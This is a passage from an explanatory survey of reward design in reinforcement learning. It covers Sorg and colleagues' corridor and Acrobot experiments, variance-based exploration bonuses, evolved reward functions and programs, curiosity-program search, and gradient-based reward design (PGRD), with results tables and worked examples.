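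The best weights on eating, model error and rarely tried actions were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047 in Dark Room, and 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048 in Windy. To see how well these rewards transfer, Sorg and colleagues also tested each one in the other world, and tested a rounded version (0.25, −1 and 0.05) in both.

| Reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
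| Fitness-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the bad squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The Dark Room reward did only 3% worse in Windy than the reward found there, and the Windy reward did no worse in Dark Room than the Dark Room reward, so the exact weights matter little between these two worlds. However, the worlds are very similar. Both have one small area where the model is wrong and a longer way around it, and the agent is the same. Sorg and colleagues describe the transfer result as small and preliminary.

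The last row of the table is also not the best possible result in Dark Room. Sorg writes that an agent that tracked its position in the dark would probably walk straight through, but he didn't build one. The penalty leads the agent to take a longer route that its model can handle, rather than helping it cross the room. The table doesn't show how much fitness the agent loses by taking this route instead of crossing.

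### A swinging arm

For the fifth experiment, Sorg and colleagues used Acrobot, a standard task they had not designed. An arm with two links hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply force only at the joint between the links. The agent has to swing the tip over a line one arm's length above the fixed joint. Fitness is minus the number of steps it needs to do this 50 times.

The agent is a Q-learner, but the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so it can't keep a separate entry for every state. Instead, it divides each of the four dimensions into k intervals and shares estimates among similar states. A small k lets it generalise widely but hides differences that matter, while a large k preserves them but slows learning. The best k isn't obvious in advance.

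The reward was β_E + β_h · h, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 to 1, and the goal is at 0.5. Setting β_E = −1 and β_h = 0 gives the fitness-based reward of −1 per step. The best reward was roughly h − 0.1 at every resolution k tested, and it beat the fitness-based reward at all of them except k = 2, where the agent's estimates were too coarse for it to use the height. From many starting values of k, changing the reward improved fitness more than changing k did.

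This reward could fail with a more skilful agent. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the agent doesn't discount, so an agent that could hold the tip at 0.4 would collect 0.3 per step for ever instead of finishing. The reward presumably works because this agent can't learn to balance the arm there.

Varying k also partly addresses an objection to all five experiments, that some of the gains might shrink if the agent with the fitness-based reward had better settings. Sorg and colleagues used an ordinary agent with fixed settings because finding an agent's best settings is intractable. In Acrobot, at least, improving k often helped less than improving the reward.

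They also claim that the kind of limit determines which reward will help, but the evidence for this is weaker. They chose each set of reward terms after working out how the agent would fail, and never gave an agent terms meant for a different weakness. The recency term helped with both a short planning depth and a hidden worm, so one term can suit more than one limit.

### A reward for uncertainty

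In these experiments, the researchers chose the reward terms by intuition and searched for the weights. In chapter 4 of his thesis, Sorg instead derives a reward mathematically from a specific limitation of the agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) present the same work in a separate paper, *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*.

Like the Bayes-adaptive agents described earlier, this agent keeps a belief about which environment it is in. To explore optimally, it would have to plan for every belief it might come to hold, and there are usually far too many. An alternative that takes less computation is to average the possible environments, weighted by the current belief, and plan as if the average were the real one. The agent still learns after each step, but its plans don't account for what it will learn.

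For example, suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time, and a second lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. In the average environment the second lever gives 0.5, so the agent always pulls the first lever. A better planner would pull the second lever once to find out which kind it is.

Sorg's bonus for taking action a in state s is

β_R · σ_R(s, a) + β_T · √( Σ_s′ σ_T(s′ | s, a)² )

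σ_R is the standard deviation, under the agent's current belief, of the mean reward for that action. σ_T is the standard deviation of the probability of landing in s′. For the second lever, σ_R is 0.5. With β_R = 0.5 the bonus is 0.25, so the lever looks worth 0.75 and the agent tries it. After one pull the agent knows what the lever pays, and the bonus disappears. A lever that the agent knows to pay out at random half the time gets no bonus, because the agent has nothing left to learn about it.

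The bonus depends on the standard deviation σ because, by Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity lies σ/√ρ or more from its mean with probability at most ρ. A bonus of σ/√ρ is therefore at least as large as the error in the average model with probability at least 1 − ρ. If the bonuses are large enough, the agent overrates every action it is unsure of. When it tries one, it either does well or learns that the action is worse than it looked.

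The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of the best policy for the true environment on all but

O( [ Σ_{s,a} C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²) ] · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps. C(s, a) is the number of tries after which the bonus for that action is very likely to stay below a small threshold. It depends on what the agent knows at the start. If the agent knows that its environment is deterministic, one try is enough. If it has to estimate the transition probabilities for every state and action separately, the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries, much like the bonus in an earlier algorithm called MBIE-EB.

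The proof assumes that the agent's initial belief is correct and that trying one action never increases the number of tries another action needs. It also applies to a version of the agent that replans only when it has tried some action often enough. Kolter and Ng's earlier bonus, proportional to 1/n, has a guarantee measured against a lower standard, the best that an agent with the same initial belief could do. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the variance-based method is slower than Kolter and Ng's.

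The weights the theorem requires are far too large in practice. For a world with five states and two actions, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a β_T of about 4,250, although no reward is above 1. Sorg found the best weights by search and reports that they tend to be much smaller than the theorem's.

He tested the bonus on two tasks. In the first, a standard test called Chain, the agent has to pass up small immediate rewards to reach a larger one at the end of five states. When the agent had to learn about each action separately, it scored 3,465 with the variance bonus, 3,462 with the 1/√n bonus, 3,430 with the 1/n bonus and 3,078 with no bonus. The standard errors were 20 to 50, so a bonus clearly helped, but the three kinds were about equally good.

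The second task, Hunt the Wumpus, is harder to explore safely. The agent has one arrow and one life in a 4 × 4 cave that contains deadly pits and a monster called the wumpus. It smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit. Its observations on one square therefore affect what it should believe about others. The agent scores 1 for killing the wumpus and loses 0.01 for each step.

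| Method | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| 1/n bonus | 0.293 |
| 1/√n bonus | 0.291 |
| No bonus | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 0.183 |

All five methods used the same correct initial belief, so the differences come from how they planned. The count-based bonuses reward any action the agent has seldom tried, even if it would learn nothing from it. With a large 1/√n bonus, the agent mostly turned in circles, which is safe but achieves nothing. BOSS samples several possible caves and plans as if it could choose which one it is in. It therefore turned and fired on its first move, in effect choosing the cave where the wumpus was in front of it.

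Sorg tried about 45 weights for each bonus and averaged each score over 500 games, so luck in picking the best weight can't explain a lead of 0.2. The variance bonus isn't perfect, because the agent sometimes keeps looking for pits after it has located the wumpus. The theorem's guarantee doesn't protect an agent in this cave either, because it compares the agent's policy with the best one from its current state, and every policy is equally good once the agent has fallen into a pit.

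### Better rewards or more planning

Finding a good reward takes computing time that the agent could use for planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish weak from strong mitigation. Weak mitigation requires only that a better reward exists, however long it takes to find. Strong mitigation means that a designer with a fixed amount of computing time does better by using part of it to find a reward than by using it all for planning.

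To test the stronger claim, Bratman and colleagues built agents that search for a reward function during their lifetimes. One part of the agent, the critic, receives the fitness-based reward and chooses a reward function for the other part, which plans. Some critics tried reward functions from a fixed list and kept each for a while before evaluating it. Others adjusted the reward function's weights gradually by following a gradient. The researchers measured computing time per decision and compared each agent with an ordinary planner that used the fitness-based reward and took equally long.

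The first world resembles the corridors in Sorg and colleagues' experiments, but it is larger and each corridor also has an endless supply of poor food. The planners looked 3 to 11 steps ahead. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner with reward search did better than a deeper planner without it. With more time, the planner without reward search did better, and at depth 11 it acted optimally.

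They then used planners that sample possible futures in a larger version of this world, one with dark rooms, and Taxi, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination.

| World | Agent's model | When reward search did better |
|---|---|---|
| Larger corridors | Correct from the start | Below about 8 ms per decision |
| Larger corridors | Learned | At every time tested |
| Dark rooms | Wrong from the start | Below about 2 ms (gradient critic) |
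| Dark rooms | Learned | At every time tested |
| Taxi | Correct from the start | Below about 4 ms (critic that changes the reward by state) |

Limiting computing time had the same effect as limiting planning depth did in 2010. The searched rewards improved performance, but the gain disappeared once the ordinary planner had enough resources. When the agents learned their own models, the searched rewards also made them explore more, which improved the models. The gain from better models might not disappear with more planning time.

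In Taxi, the critic had to choose different rewards in different states, in effect setting subgoals such as a place to drive to. A critic that chose one reward for all states did badly, because no single reward on its list was very useful in every state. When the planner also had to learn its model, even the critic that could vary its reward by state did badly. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planner's changing behaviour may have misled the critic.

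In the first world, the critic's reward terms included the distance to the food, and the ordinary planner had no equivalent information, so the comparison isn't purely about computing time. In the larger corridors and the dark rooms, Bratman and colleagues replaced this term with one for model error, and reward search still did better when computing time was short.

Their largest test was the board game Othello, against a fixed opponent. The reward had a weight for each square of the board, and the critic adjusted the weights over 30,000 games. Adjusting the weights nearly doubled the computing time per move in one of the larger settings, but agents with reward search still played better than agents without it when given equal computing time, on both 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards.

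However, the ordinary planner learned nothing from one game to the next, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of a better reward from the benefit of learning over thousands of games. A fairer comparison would be with a planner that uses those games to learn a score for the positions where its calculations stop. Sorg included such a planner in his own Othello experiments and concluded that a searched reward does better than a learned score when the planner makes approximations in the first steps of its calculations.

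## Evolving reward functions and reward programs

An exhaustive search tests every candidate reward, including thousands that differ only slightly from rewards with very low scores. An evolutionary search uses the scores so far to decide which rewards to try next. This makes it practical to search much larger reward spaces, including ones where each candidate is a small program instead of a short list of numbers.

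### The algorithm

The designer starts with a population of, say, 100 reward functions, usually chosen at random, and then repeats four steps:

1. For each reward function, train a new agent from scratch for a whole lifetime in each of several sampled environments, and average its fitness.
2. Keep the reward functions with the highest averages as parents and drop the rest (selection).
3. Build new reward functions by taking some parts from one parent and the rest from another (recombination).
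4. Make small random changes to the new reward functions (mutation), and return to step 1.

Each round is a generation. The designer discards the trained agents after scoring them, so the next generation inherits reward functions but nothing the agents learned.

In Hungry-Thirsty, the small world where an agent can't eat while it is thirsty, a reward function consisted of four numbers. A mutation might raise the penalty for thirst from 0.02 to 0.03. Recombination might combine a good thirst penalty from one parent with a good reward for eating from another.

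Recombining two good reward functions can also produce a bad one. Suppose two parents have the same four numbers, except that one parent's are all ten times smaller. Their agents behave almost identically, because only the relative sizes of the rewards matter much. A child that takes its reward for eating from the smaller set and its thirst penalty from the larger one has a penalty ten times too large relative to that reward. Its agent will probably drink too often and eat too little.

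The scores are also noisy. If a reward function retains its first score, one lucky set of lifetimes can keep it in the population permanently, and its offspring can crowd out better rewards. Retesting the survivors in every generation makes this less likely but requires more lifetimes.

### What a search costs

The number of simulated steps is the number of candidates times the number of environments times the length of a lifetime. With 100 reward functions, 50 generations, the 12 layouts of Hungry-Thirsty and lifetimes of 75,000 steps, that is

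100 × 50 × 12 × 75,000 = 4.5 billion steps

An exhaustive search that allows eight values for each case has to test 8ⁿ rewards if there are n cases. This table compares the two at one lifetime per layout:

| Facts the reward can depend on | Cases | Steps, exhaustive search | Steps, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and thirst | 4 | 3.7 billion | 4.5 billion |
| One more yes-or-no fact | 8 | 15 trillion | 4.5 billion |
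| Hunger, thirst and position on the grid | 144 | about 10¹³⁶ | 4.5 billion |

At a million steps per second, 4.5 billion steps take 75 minutes and 15 trillion take about 175 days. Evolution has no advantage on the four-case problem.

The last column stays the same only because the designer fixed the budget in advance. With eight cases, 5,000 candidates are 0.03% of the list, and the best reward may well be among those left untested. The search may also never try the fitness-based reward unless the designer puts it into the first population.

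Evolution does better than random guessing only if similar reward functions tend to have similar fitness. Small mutations can lead to the best value of the thirst penalty if fitness rises steadily towards that value, but they are no better than random guesses if fitness is low everywhere else.

### Inherited goals

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman evolved something like a reward function 17 years before Singh and colleagues posed the optimal reward problem. They wanted to know whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Their simulated world contained plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees that gave shelter.

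Each agent had two small neural networks, which are functions with adjustable numerical weights. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move. The agent inherited its starting weights and changed them by learning. The evaluation network turned the same input into a single number for how good the situation was. The agent inherited these weights too, but they never changed during its life. The reward for a move was the change in this number:

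r = E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1})

Here x_t is what the agent senses at step t, and E is its evaluation network. If E's output went up, the agent became more likely to make the same move in that situation, and if it went down, less likely.

This reward resembles a potential-based shaping bonus with γ = 1, but it isn't neutral here, because the agent has no other reward and judges each move by the next change in E. The agent therefore learns to move towards whatever its evaluation network scores highly. If the network scores carnivores highly, the agent learns to approach them and is killed.

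Agents in this world reproduced when they found enough food, not according to a computed fitness score. Their offspring inherited slightly mutated versions of both networks. Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

The original article left out the learning rates and gave no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with published code and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial lasted until the whole population was dead, or for at most 2,000 steps. They also tried agents in which two soft if-then rules replaced each neural network:

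| Agents | Mean steps, neural networks | Populations alive at the end | Mean steps, if-then rules | Populations alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% | 1,277 | 23% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% | 1,149 | 14% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% | 1,013 | 6% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3% | | |
| Random movement (no policy) | 864 | 3% | | |

Combining learning and evolution still gives the best result, but with neural networks, the combination gains only about 60 steps over learning alone, and evolution alone does worse than moving at random. Half of these populations died within 900 steps, which leaves little time for selection to work. Replacing the networks with rules helped more than adding evolution did. But the rules replaced both the behaviour and the evaluation, so the 202 extra steps can't be credited to a better form of reward.

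### How good behaviour protects a bad reward

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe two effects from these long runs, which lasted more than three million steps.

The first is the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour gradually becomes innate. Early agents had to learn to approach plants, using feedback from their evaluation networks. Agents born with some tendency to approach plants had a head start, so selection favoured them, and after many generations their descendants approached plants from birth.

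The second effect, called shielding, can then follow. If agents already approach plants at birth, a mutation that makes the evaluation network rate plants as neutral does little immediate harm. The inherited behaviour shields such mutations from selection, so the evaluation network can decay while the population still looks healthy. If conditions change and the agents have to learn again, they may learn the wrong behaviour from the faulty network. Ackley and Littman name shielding as one factor in what happened to their population. The 2026 runs were far too short to test for either effect.

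The standard search avoids this problem because every agent starts with an empty table, so inherited behaviour cannot mask a bad reward. However, each agent has to learn everything from scratch.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that the system an animal uses to judge its actions has to evolve along with those actions, and their simulations evolved both together.

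Two projects from 2008 were closer to engineering. As Singh and colleagues describe them, Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find shaping rewards together with other settings of the learning algorithm. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so this search could make agents learn faster but couldn't give them different goals. In Uchibe and Doya's project, the agent maximised its intrinsic reward, and the rewards that define the task served as constraints.

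### Rewards written as programs

A table of rewards needs a separate number for every case, so it soon becomes too large. A program can be short however many facts are available, because it doesn't have to use them all. Niekum evolved such programs for Hungry-Thirsty using PushGP, which evolves code in the Push language.

A Push program is a sequence of numbers, inputs and instructions. It uses a stack, which is a pile of values. Numbers and inputs go on top of the pile, and an instruction takes its inputs from the top and puts its result back there. Let "hungry" and "thirsty" each be 1 if true and 0 if not, and consider this made-up program:

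1, hungry, subtract, thirsty, 0.04, multiply, subtract

The first three items leave 1 − hungry on the stack. The next three put 0.04 × thirsty on top of it. The last instruction subtracts the second value from the first, so the reward is

1 − hungry − 0.04 × thirsty

The agent gets a reward of 1 after a meal and loses 0.04 whenever it is thirsty. An instruction does nothing if the stack holds too few values, so a program still runs after mutation or recombination has cut it up, whereas most ordinary code would crash.

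A mutated program can run and still be useless. If a mutation deletes the last "subtract", the value on top of the stack is 0.04 × thirsty, so the agent is rewarded for being thirsty and gets nothing for eating. A small change to a program can therefore have a much larger effect than a small change to a number.

The evolved reward that beat the exhaustive search used only hunger and thirst as inputs. When Niekum added the agent's two coordinates, the best reward was slightly better, though this search lagged behind the simpler one for about ten generations before overtaking it.

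The coordinates may have helped because food and water are always in corners, but Niekum doesn't print the winning program, so it isn't clear whether the program used them this way.

He also added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and progress slowed relatively little. A table covering hunger, thirst and four such numbers would need 2,500 entries, while a program can ignore the random numbers. However, these inputs were easy to reject, because a random number is unrelated to fitness in every layout and is unlikely to look useful for long by chance. An input that happened to track the food in the sampled environments, but not elsewhere, would be harder to reject.

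The two-page paper describes these results as early. It shows the fitness values only as curves and doesn't give the population size or the number of times Niekum repeated the search.

### Three places to look for a better reward

The fuller account, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), reports that evolved rewards beat the natural task-based ones. It names three classes of problem where a search might be particularly useful: distributions of environments, environments that change over time, and short lifetimes.

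Hungry-Thirsty, with its 12 layouts, is an example of the first class. The version of Boxes in which food appears halfway through the agent's life is an example of the second, and Fish-or-Bait with a short horizon is an example of the third.

In all three classes, an ordinary agent has too little relevant experience, because it is new to the environment, its experience is out of date, or its life will soon end. The search evaluates rewards over many complete lifetimes, so the reward it selects can make up for some of the missing experience. By the same reasoning, a searched reward should help least over a long life in one unchanging environment, unless the agent has some other limit, such as a short planning depth.

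### Weights for simulated robots

Larger experiments followed once researchers could train hundreds of agents in parallel. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards to train a simulated four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to run, and a humanoid that has to stand up. They measured fitness by the distance travelled or, in the standing task, the height reached.

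Each candidate reward gave different weights to the terms that these tasks already use. For the running humanoid, the terms were forward speed, the effort of its movements, the force of its impacts, and a bonus for staying alive. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and scored each agent over 50 runs.

The first 100 weightings were random. After that, a Gaussian process (a statistical model) used the scores so far to estimate the fitness of untried weightings, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The search then tried weightings whose estimated fitness was high or uncertain. This works well with only a few weights, because fitness is then likely to vary smoothly enough for the model to predict it. The method used neither mutation nor recombination, despite the word "evolving" in the title.

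They ran every search with two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. For comparison, they used the same search tool to tune learning settings such as the learning rate and discount factor, while the reward search kept the defaults. With SAC, reward search did better on all four tasks. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks, but the result on the running humanoid was 489% better. With PPO, reward search did better on the walker and the running humanoid but not on the other two tasks.

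Here are the weights found for the running humanoid, where only distance counted:

| Term | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Effort (a cost) | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impacts (a cost) | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The fitness measure doesn't include effort or impacts, but both rewards penalise them. A humanoid that avoids violent movements probably falls less and so gets further. The terms have different units, so the numbers can't be compared directly within a column, only between the two columns. Relative to speed, the PPO agent's reward penalises impacts about 12 times as heavily as the SAC agent's. Both agents have the same body and goal, so the difference fits the theory that the best reward depends on the learner. It may also be partly chance, since Faust and colleagues report only one set of weights for each combination,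 and quite different weights might do almost equally well.

The comparison with tuned settings is fairer than many earlier ones because both searches could pick their luckiest agent. But it doesn't quite answer the question in the optimal reward problem, where the optimal reward is the one that produces the best agents on average. Faust and colleagues kept the single best trained agent. That may be enough for an engineer building one robot, but someone who wants to reuse the reward with a new agent or another body needs to know whether it works reliably.

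Their searches also required a lot of training. With PPO, each humanoid agent trained for about 158 million steps. Searching for a reward with four weights used 1,000 agents and so took up to 158 billion steps, about 35 times the 4.5 billion in the Hungry-Thirsty calculation.

### Fitness has to be informative too

Faust and colleagues scored the standing task by the humanoid's height, which made it possible to compare reward weightings even when agents failed to stand. Few agents ever reached standing height, about 1.4 metres. Many got stuck at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, perhaps sitting or on one knee. If the score had recorded only whether the humanoid stood up, all of these would have scored zero, and the search would have had no basis for favouring weightings that were closer to working.

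The reward search therefore has the same difficulty as the chess program that learns only from wins. A reward found by search can give the agent frequent feedback, but the search still depends on a fitness measure that distinguishes bad candidates from slightly less bad ones.

The choice of fitness measure also affected the result, but neither measure led the best SAC agents to stand up in the ordinary sense. When fitness was height, no agent stood up fully, and the best SAC agents rose to a steady crouch. When fitness was the task's standard score, which also counts effort and impacts, the best SAC agent repeatedly stood up and fell over.

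### Changing the reward while the agent trains

Training a new agent for every candidate reward function takes a great deal of computation when each agent needs billions of steps. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) avoided this by evolving rewards and agents together. Their agents played the capture-the-flag mode of Quake III Arena, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The goal was to win the match, but an agent received the result only at the end.

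Each agent in the population had its own internal reward, a weighted sum of game events such as picking up a flag. The agents played thousands of matches in parallel. Occasionally, a weaker agent copied a stronger one's network and reward weights, made small random changes to the reward weights, and continued training. The agents eventually won more often than strong human players. They also used a new network design that worked on two timescales, so their win rate doesn't show how much the evolved rewards contributed.

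No agent here learned from scratch under the final reward. The agents developed their skills under a series of earlier rewards, and the final one may be good only for an agent that already knows how to play. Shielding is therefore possible again, because an agent that inherits strong play can win for a while with a poor reward. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a winning agent, but it means the final weights may not show what a beginner should be rewarded for.

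### Searching 52,000 kinds of curiosity

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for programs that compute an intrinsic reward. They built these programs from much larger components than Push instructions, including whole neural networks that keep learning during the agent's life, memories of recent states, and measures of distance. Programs built from these components could compute curiosity bonuses that researchers had designed by hand, as well as many that nobody had tried.

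Programs could have at most seven operations. Removing duplicates and programs whose internal learning could succeed without using the data left about 52,000. Fitness in the first stage was the number of different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world during 2,500 steps. Testing all the programs in the hardest environments would have taken decades on one graphics processor, so only those that did best in the grid world were tested in harder environments.

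Alet and colleagues also saved time by stopping a program early if its agent was clearly doing worse than those of the best 625 programs so far. They predicted each untested program's score from the ten most similar programs already tested, judging similarity by how often each operation occurred. The search usually tested the program with the highest predicted score, but one time in ten it picked one at random. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the real scores, but they estimate that testing 26,000 programs this way still found 88% of the top 1%. The whole search took 13 processor-days, spread over 32 processors.

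This method also didn't mutate or recombine programs. Alet and colleagues note that adding or removing one operation can change a program's behaviour drastically, which makes the space of programs hard to search. Even so, 13 of the 16 best programs were variants of the same idea, so similar programs could perform well. An evolutionary search might have found these variants too, but Alet and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

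A small network learns to predict the agent's action from the state that follows it. Because the agent's actions come from its policy, the network gradually learns to imitate what the agent usually does in each place. The agent then gets a large reward whenever it moves between two states with very different predicted actions. In a building, it might get this reward for going from a corridor, where it usually walks straight, to a corner, where it usually turns. Alet and colleagues had not seen this bonus in earlier work and suspect that it looked too simple for anyone to expect it to work.

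### From the grid world to other bodies

In the grid world, fitness was exploration itself, so it isn't surprising that the search found rewards for exploring. The more interesting question is whether they help agents with other goals. For this, Alet and colleagues needed a way to combine the intrinsic reward i with the real reward r. They searched about 2,500 formulas in a task called lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, and the best was

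r̂ = [ (1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r ] / (1 + i)

Here t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. At the start, t/T is 0 and r̂ equals i, so the agent ignores the real reward. At the end, t/T is 1, and if i is small, r̂ is close to r. The reward differs most from fitness early in the agent's life, when the agent knows least, so the agent starts by exploring and gradually turns to the task.

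They tested 2,000 of the best grid-world programs on lunar lander and on Acrobot, the swinging arm. These tasks have lifetimes 15 to 20 times as long and use lists of numbers instead of images. More than 90% of the programs that had done significantly well in the grid world also did well here. They then tried the top 16 on two simulated bodies, the ant and a one-legged hopper, over 500,000 steps. The ranges show the mean score plus or minus one standard deviation of that mean:

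| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Found by search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Designed by researchers | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The searched rewards clearly beat the constant and random ones and were about as good as three published curiosity bonuses. Alet and colleagues call the searched and published rewards statistically equivalent, but with two runs per program, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, and the middle of the range is higher for the published bonuses on both bodies. On Acrobot, the searched programs did better than the published ones.

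Lunar lander wasn't a completely new environment, because the formula for combining the rewards came from it. Acrobot, the ant and the hopper are cleaner tests. The programs carried over to them partly because they use general terms such as "the next state" and "the action", and the network inside them is rebuilt for each body. The thirst penalty from Hungry-Thirsty is meaningless for a hopper, but a bonus for moving between places where the agent acts differently can be computed in both environments.

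## Learning the reward by gradient

An evolutionary search measures only the agent's fitness over each lifetime, so it has to find better rewards by trial and error. But the designer usually knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, because she chose its algorithm. Gradient methods use this knowledge to calculate how to adjust each part of the reward to increase fitness. Some can improve a single agent's reward during its life, without training a new agent for every candidate reward.

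### From reward to behaviour to fitness

Let η stand for the adjustable numbers in a reward function, such as the weights on hunger and novelty. Changing η affects fitness only through the agent's policy. If θ now stands for the numbers that define the policy, the chain rule of calculus gives

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ) · (dθ/dη)

The first factor is how much expected fitness J changes when the policy changes slightly. The second is how much the policy changes when the reward does. With several reward parameters, the product is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The designer moves η a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats.

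Policy-gradient algorithms, which improve a policy by making successful actions more likely, already estimate the first factor. The second factor depends on how the agent plans or learns, and the methods below differ mainly in how they compute it.

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is poorly suited to gradient methods, because a small change in reward usually leaves its choice unchanged and occasionally flips it. These methods therefore use agents that choose with some randomness. A common rule is the softmax, which picks each action a with probability proportional to e^Q(a), where Q(a) is the action's score.

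Take the berry picker in fertile soil and reduce its life to one choice. It can pick berries for three days, for a fitness of 3, or dig for two days and harvest on the third, for a fitness of 9. It is short-sighted, and the first day's reward is 1 for berries and η for digging. Its probability of digging is

p = e^η / (e^η + e¹)

At η = 0, p is 0.269 and expected fitness is 3 + 6p = 4.61. The slope of expected fitness with respect to η is 6p(1 − p) = 1.18, which is positive, so a larger reward for digging raises fitness. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises η to 0.59, p to 0.399 and expected fitness to 5.39.

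The agent doesn't have to know both fitness values in advance. After each life, it can multiply the fitness it obtained by the slope of the log probability of its choice, which is 1 − p for digging and −p for berries. A life of digging gives 9 × 0.731 = 6.58, and a life of berries gives 3 × (−0.269) = −0.81. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 1.18 again. But at the start, 73% of lives are spent on berries and push η the wrong way, so the steps have to be small enough for the errors to average out.

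### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, applied this idea to agents that plan. Their algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), adjusts the reward during a single lifetime. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead with its model and its current reward, which gives every action a a score Q(a). It also computes ∇Q(a), the slopes of that score with respect to the reward weights.
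2. It picks an action by softmax, with probabilities μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)). A larger τ makes the choice less random.
3. It updates a fading record z of its recent choices: z ← ξz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ_b μ(b)∇Q(b)], where a is the action it took and ξ is a number below 1.
4. It receives the fitness f for that step and updates the weights: η ← η + α(f·z − λη).

The record z points in the direction that would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. If the agent then eats a worm, the update moves the reward in that direction. The term λη keeps the weights from growing without limit.

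The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how long ago the agent last visited a place. In the first step, the slope of an action's score with respect to one weight is therefore the expected discounted total of that weight's feature along the plan the agent currently rates highest. The agent can add up these totals while it plans, and the extra computation grows in proportion to the number of weights.

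Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge to a stable point of an approximate gradient, typically a local optimum. The proof requires a fixed model, a world in which the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, a positive λ, and a learning rate α that shrinks suitably over time. The experiments used a constant α and set λ to zero, and the agent sometimes learned its model as it went along, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

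If the planning depth is zero, the agent's scores are just its immediate rewards, and PGRD becomes an existing policy-gradient method called OLPOMDP. Sorg and colleagues also show that planning doesn't restrict what the agent can do, provided that the reward has a separate number for every observation o and action a. Suppose the designer wants the planner's scores to be C(o, a). She can set the reward to

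R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b C(o′, b)

where T is the agent's model. The planner will add back exactly what the second term subtracts, whether or not T is accurate. A good enough reward can therefore cancel the effect of any model, however bad, but this says nothing about how long it takes to find.

### Correct, poor and partial models

The first tests again used the bird in the three corridors, with moves that failed one time in ten. In this version, planning six steps ahead was enough. The agents started with the fitness-based reward and learned a correct model from experience. Comparison agents learned the same model but kept the fitness-based reward.

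Adjusting the reward made no difference at depth 6, but at every smaller depth, fitness rose over 5,000 steps to well above that of agents with a fixed reward, so the improvement didn't come only from the better model. The best reward space depended on the depth. A table of 324 numbers, one for each observation and action, let agents approach the best possible result at every depth. A much smaller space based on recency worked faster at depths 3 to 5 but fell short of the best result at lower depths.

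In the second test, the agents had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. With the table of rewards, agents at every planning depth still reached the best possible fitness eventually, as the theory suggested, but they took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper planning made learning slower, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. A designer who knew the model was this bad would have done better to switch off planning.

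In the third test, the bird could again see the worm only when they were on the same square, and the learned model predicted worms at the corridor ends from how often the bird had found them there. With the recency-based reward, PGRD improved fitness at every planning depth, though only a little at depth zero. With a fixed reward, agents that planned did worse than one that didn't plan. Sorg adds in his thesis that agents with the table of rewards did poorly on this test because the table held no information about the past. So PGRD can find good weights for the features it is given, but someone still has to supply a feature that records where the agent has been.

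PGRD also helped on Acrobot, the swinging arm, where the agent had a perfect model but couldn't plan far enough to reach the goal. Planning six steps ahead with an adjusted reward did better than adjusting the reward without planning.

### Marble Maze and Othello

A more common remedy for shallow planning is a leaf-evaluation function, which scores the last position in each plan and is equivalent to potential-based shaping. A general reward can also depend on the route to that position. Sorg trained both with PGRD to test whether the general reward does better.

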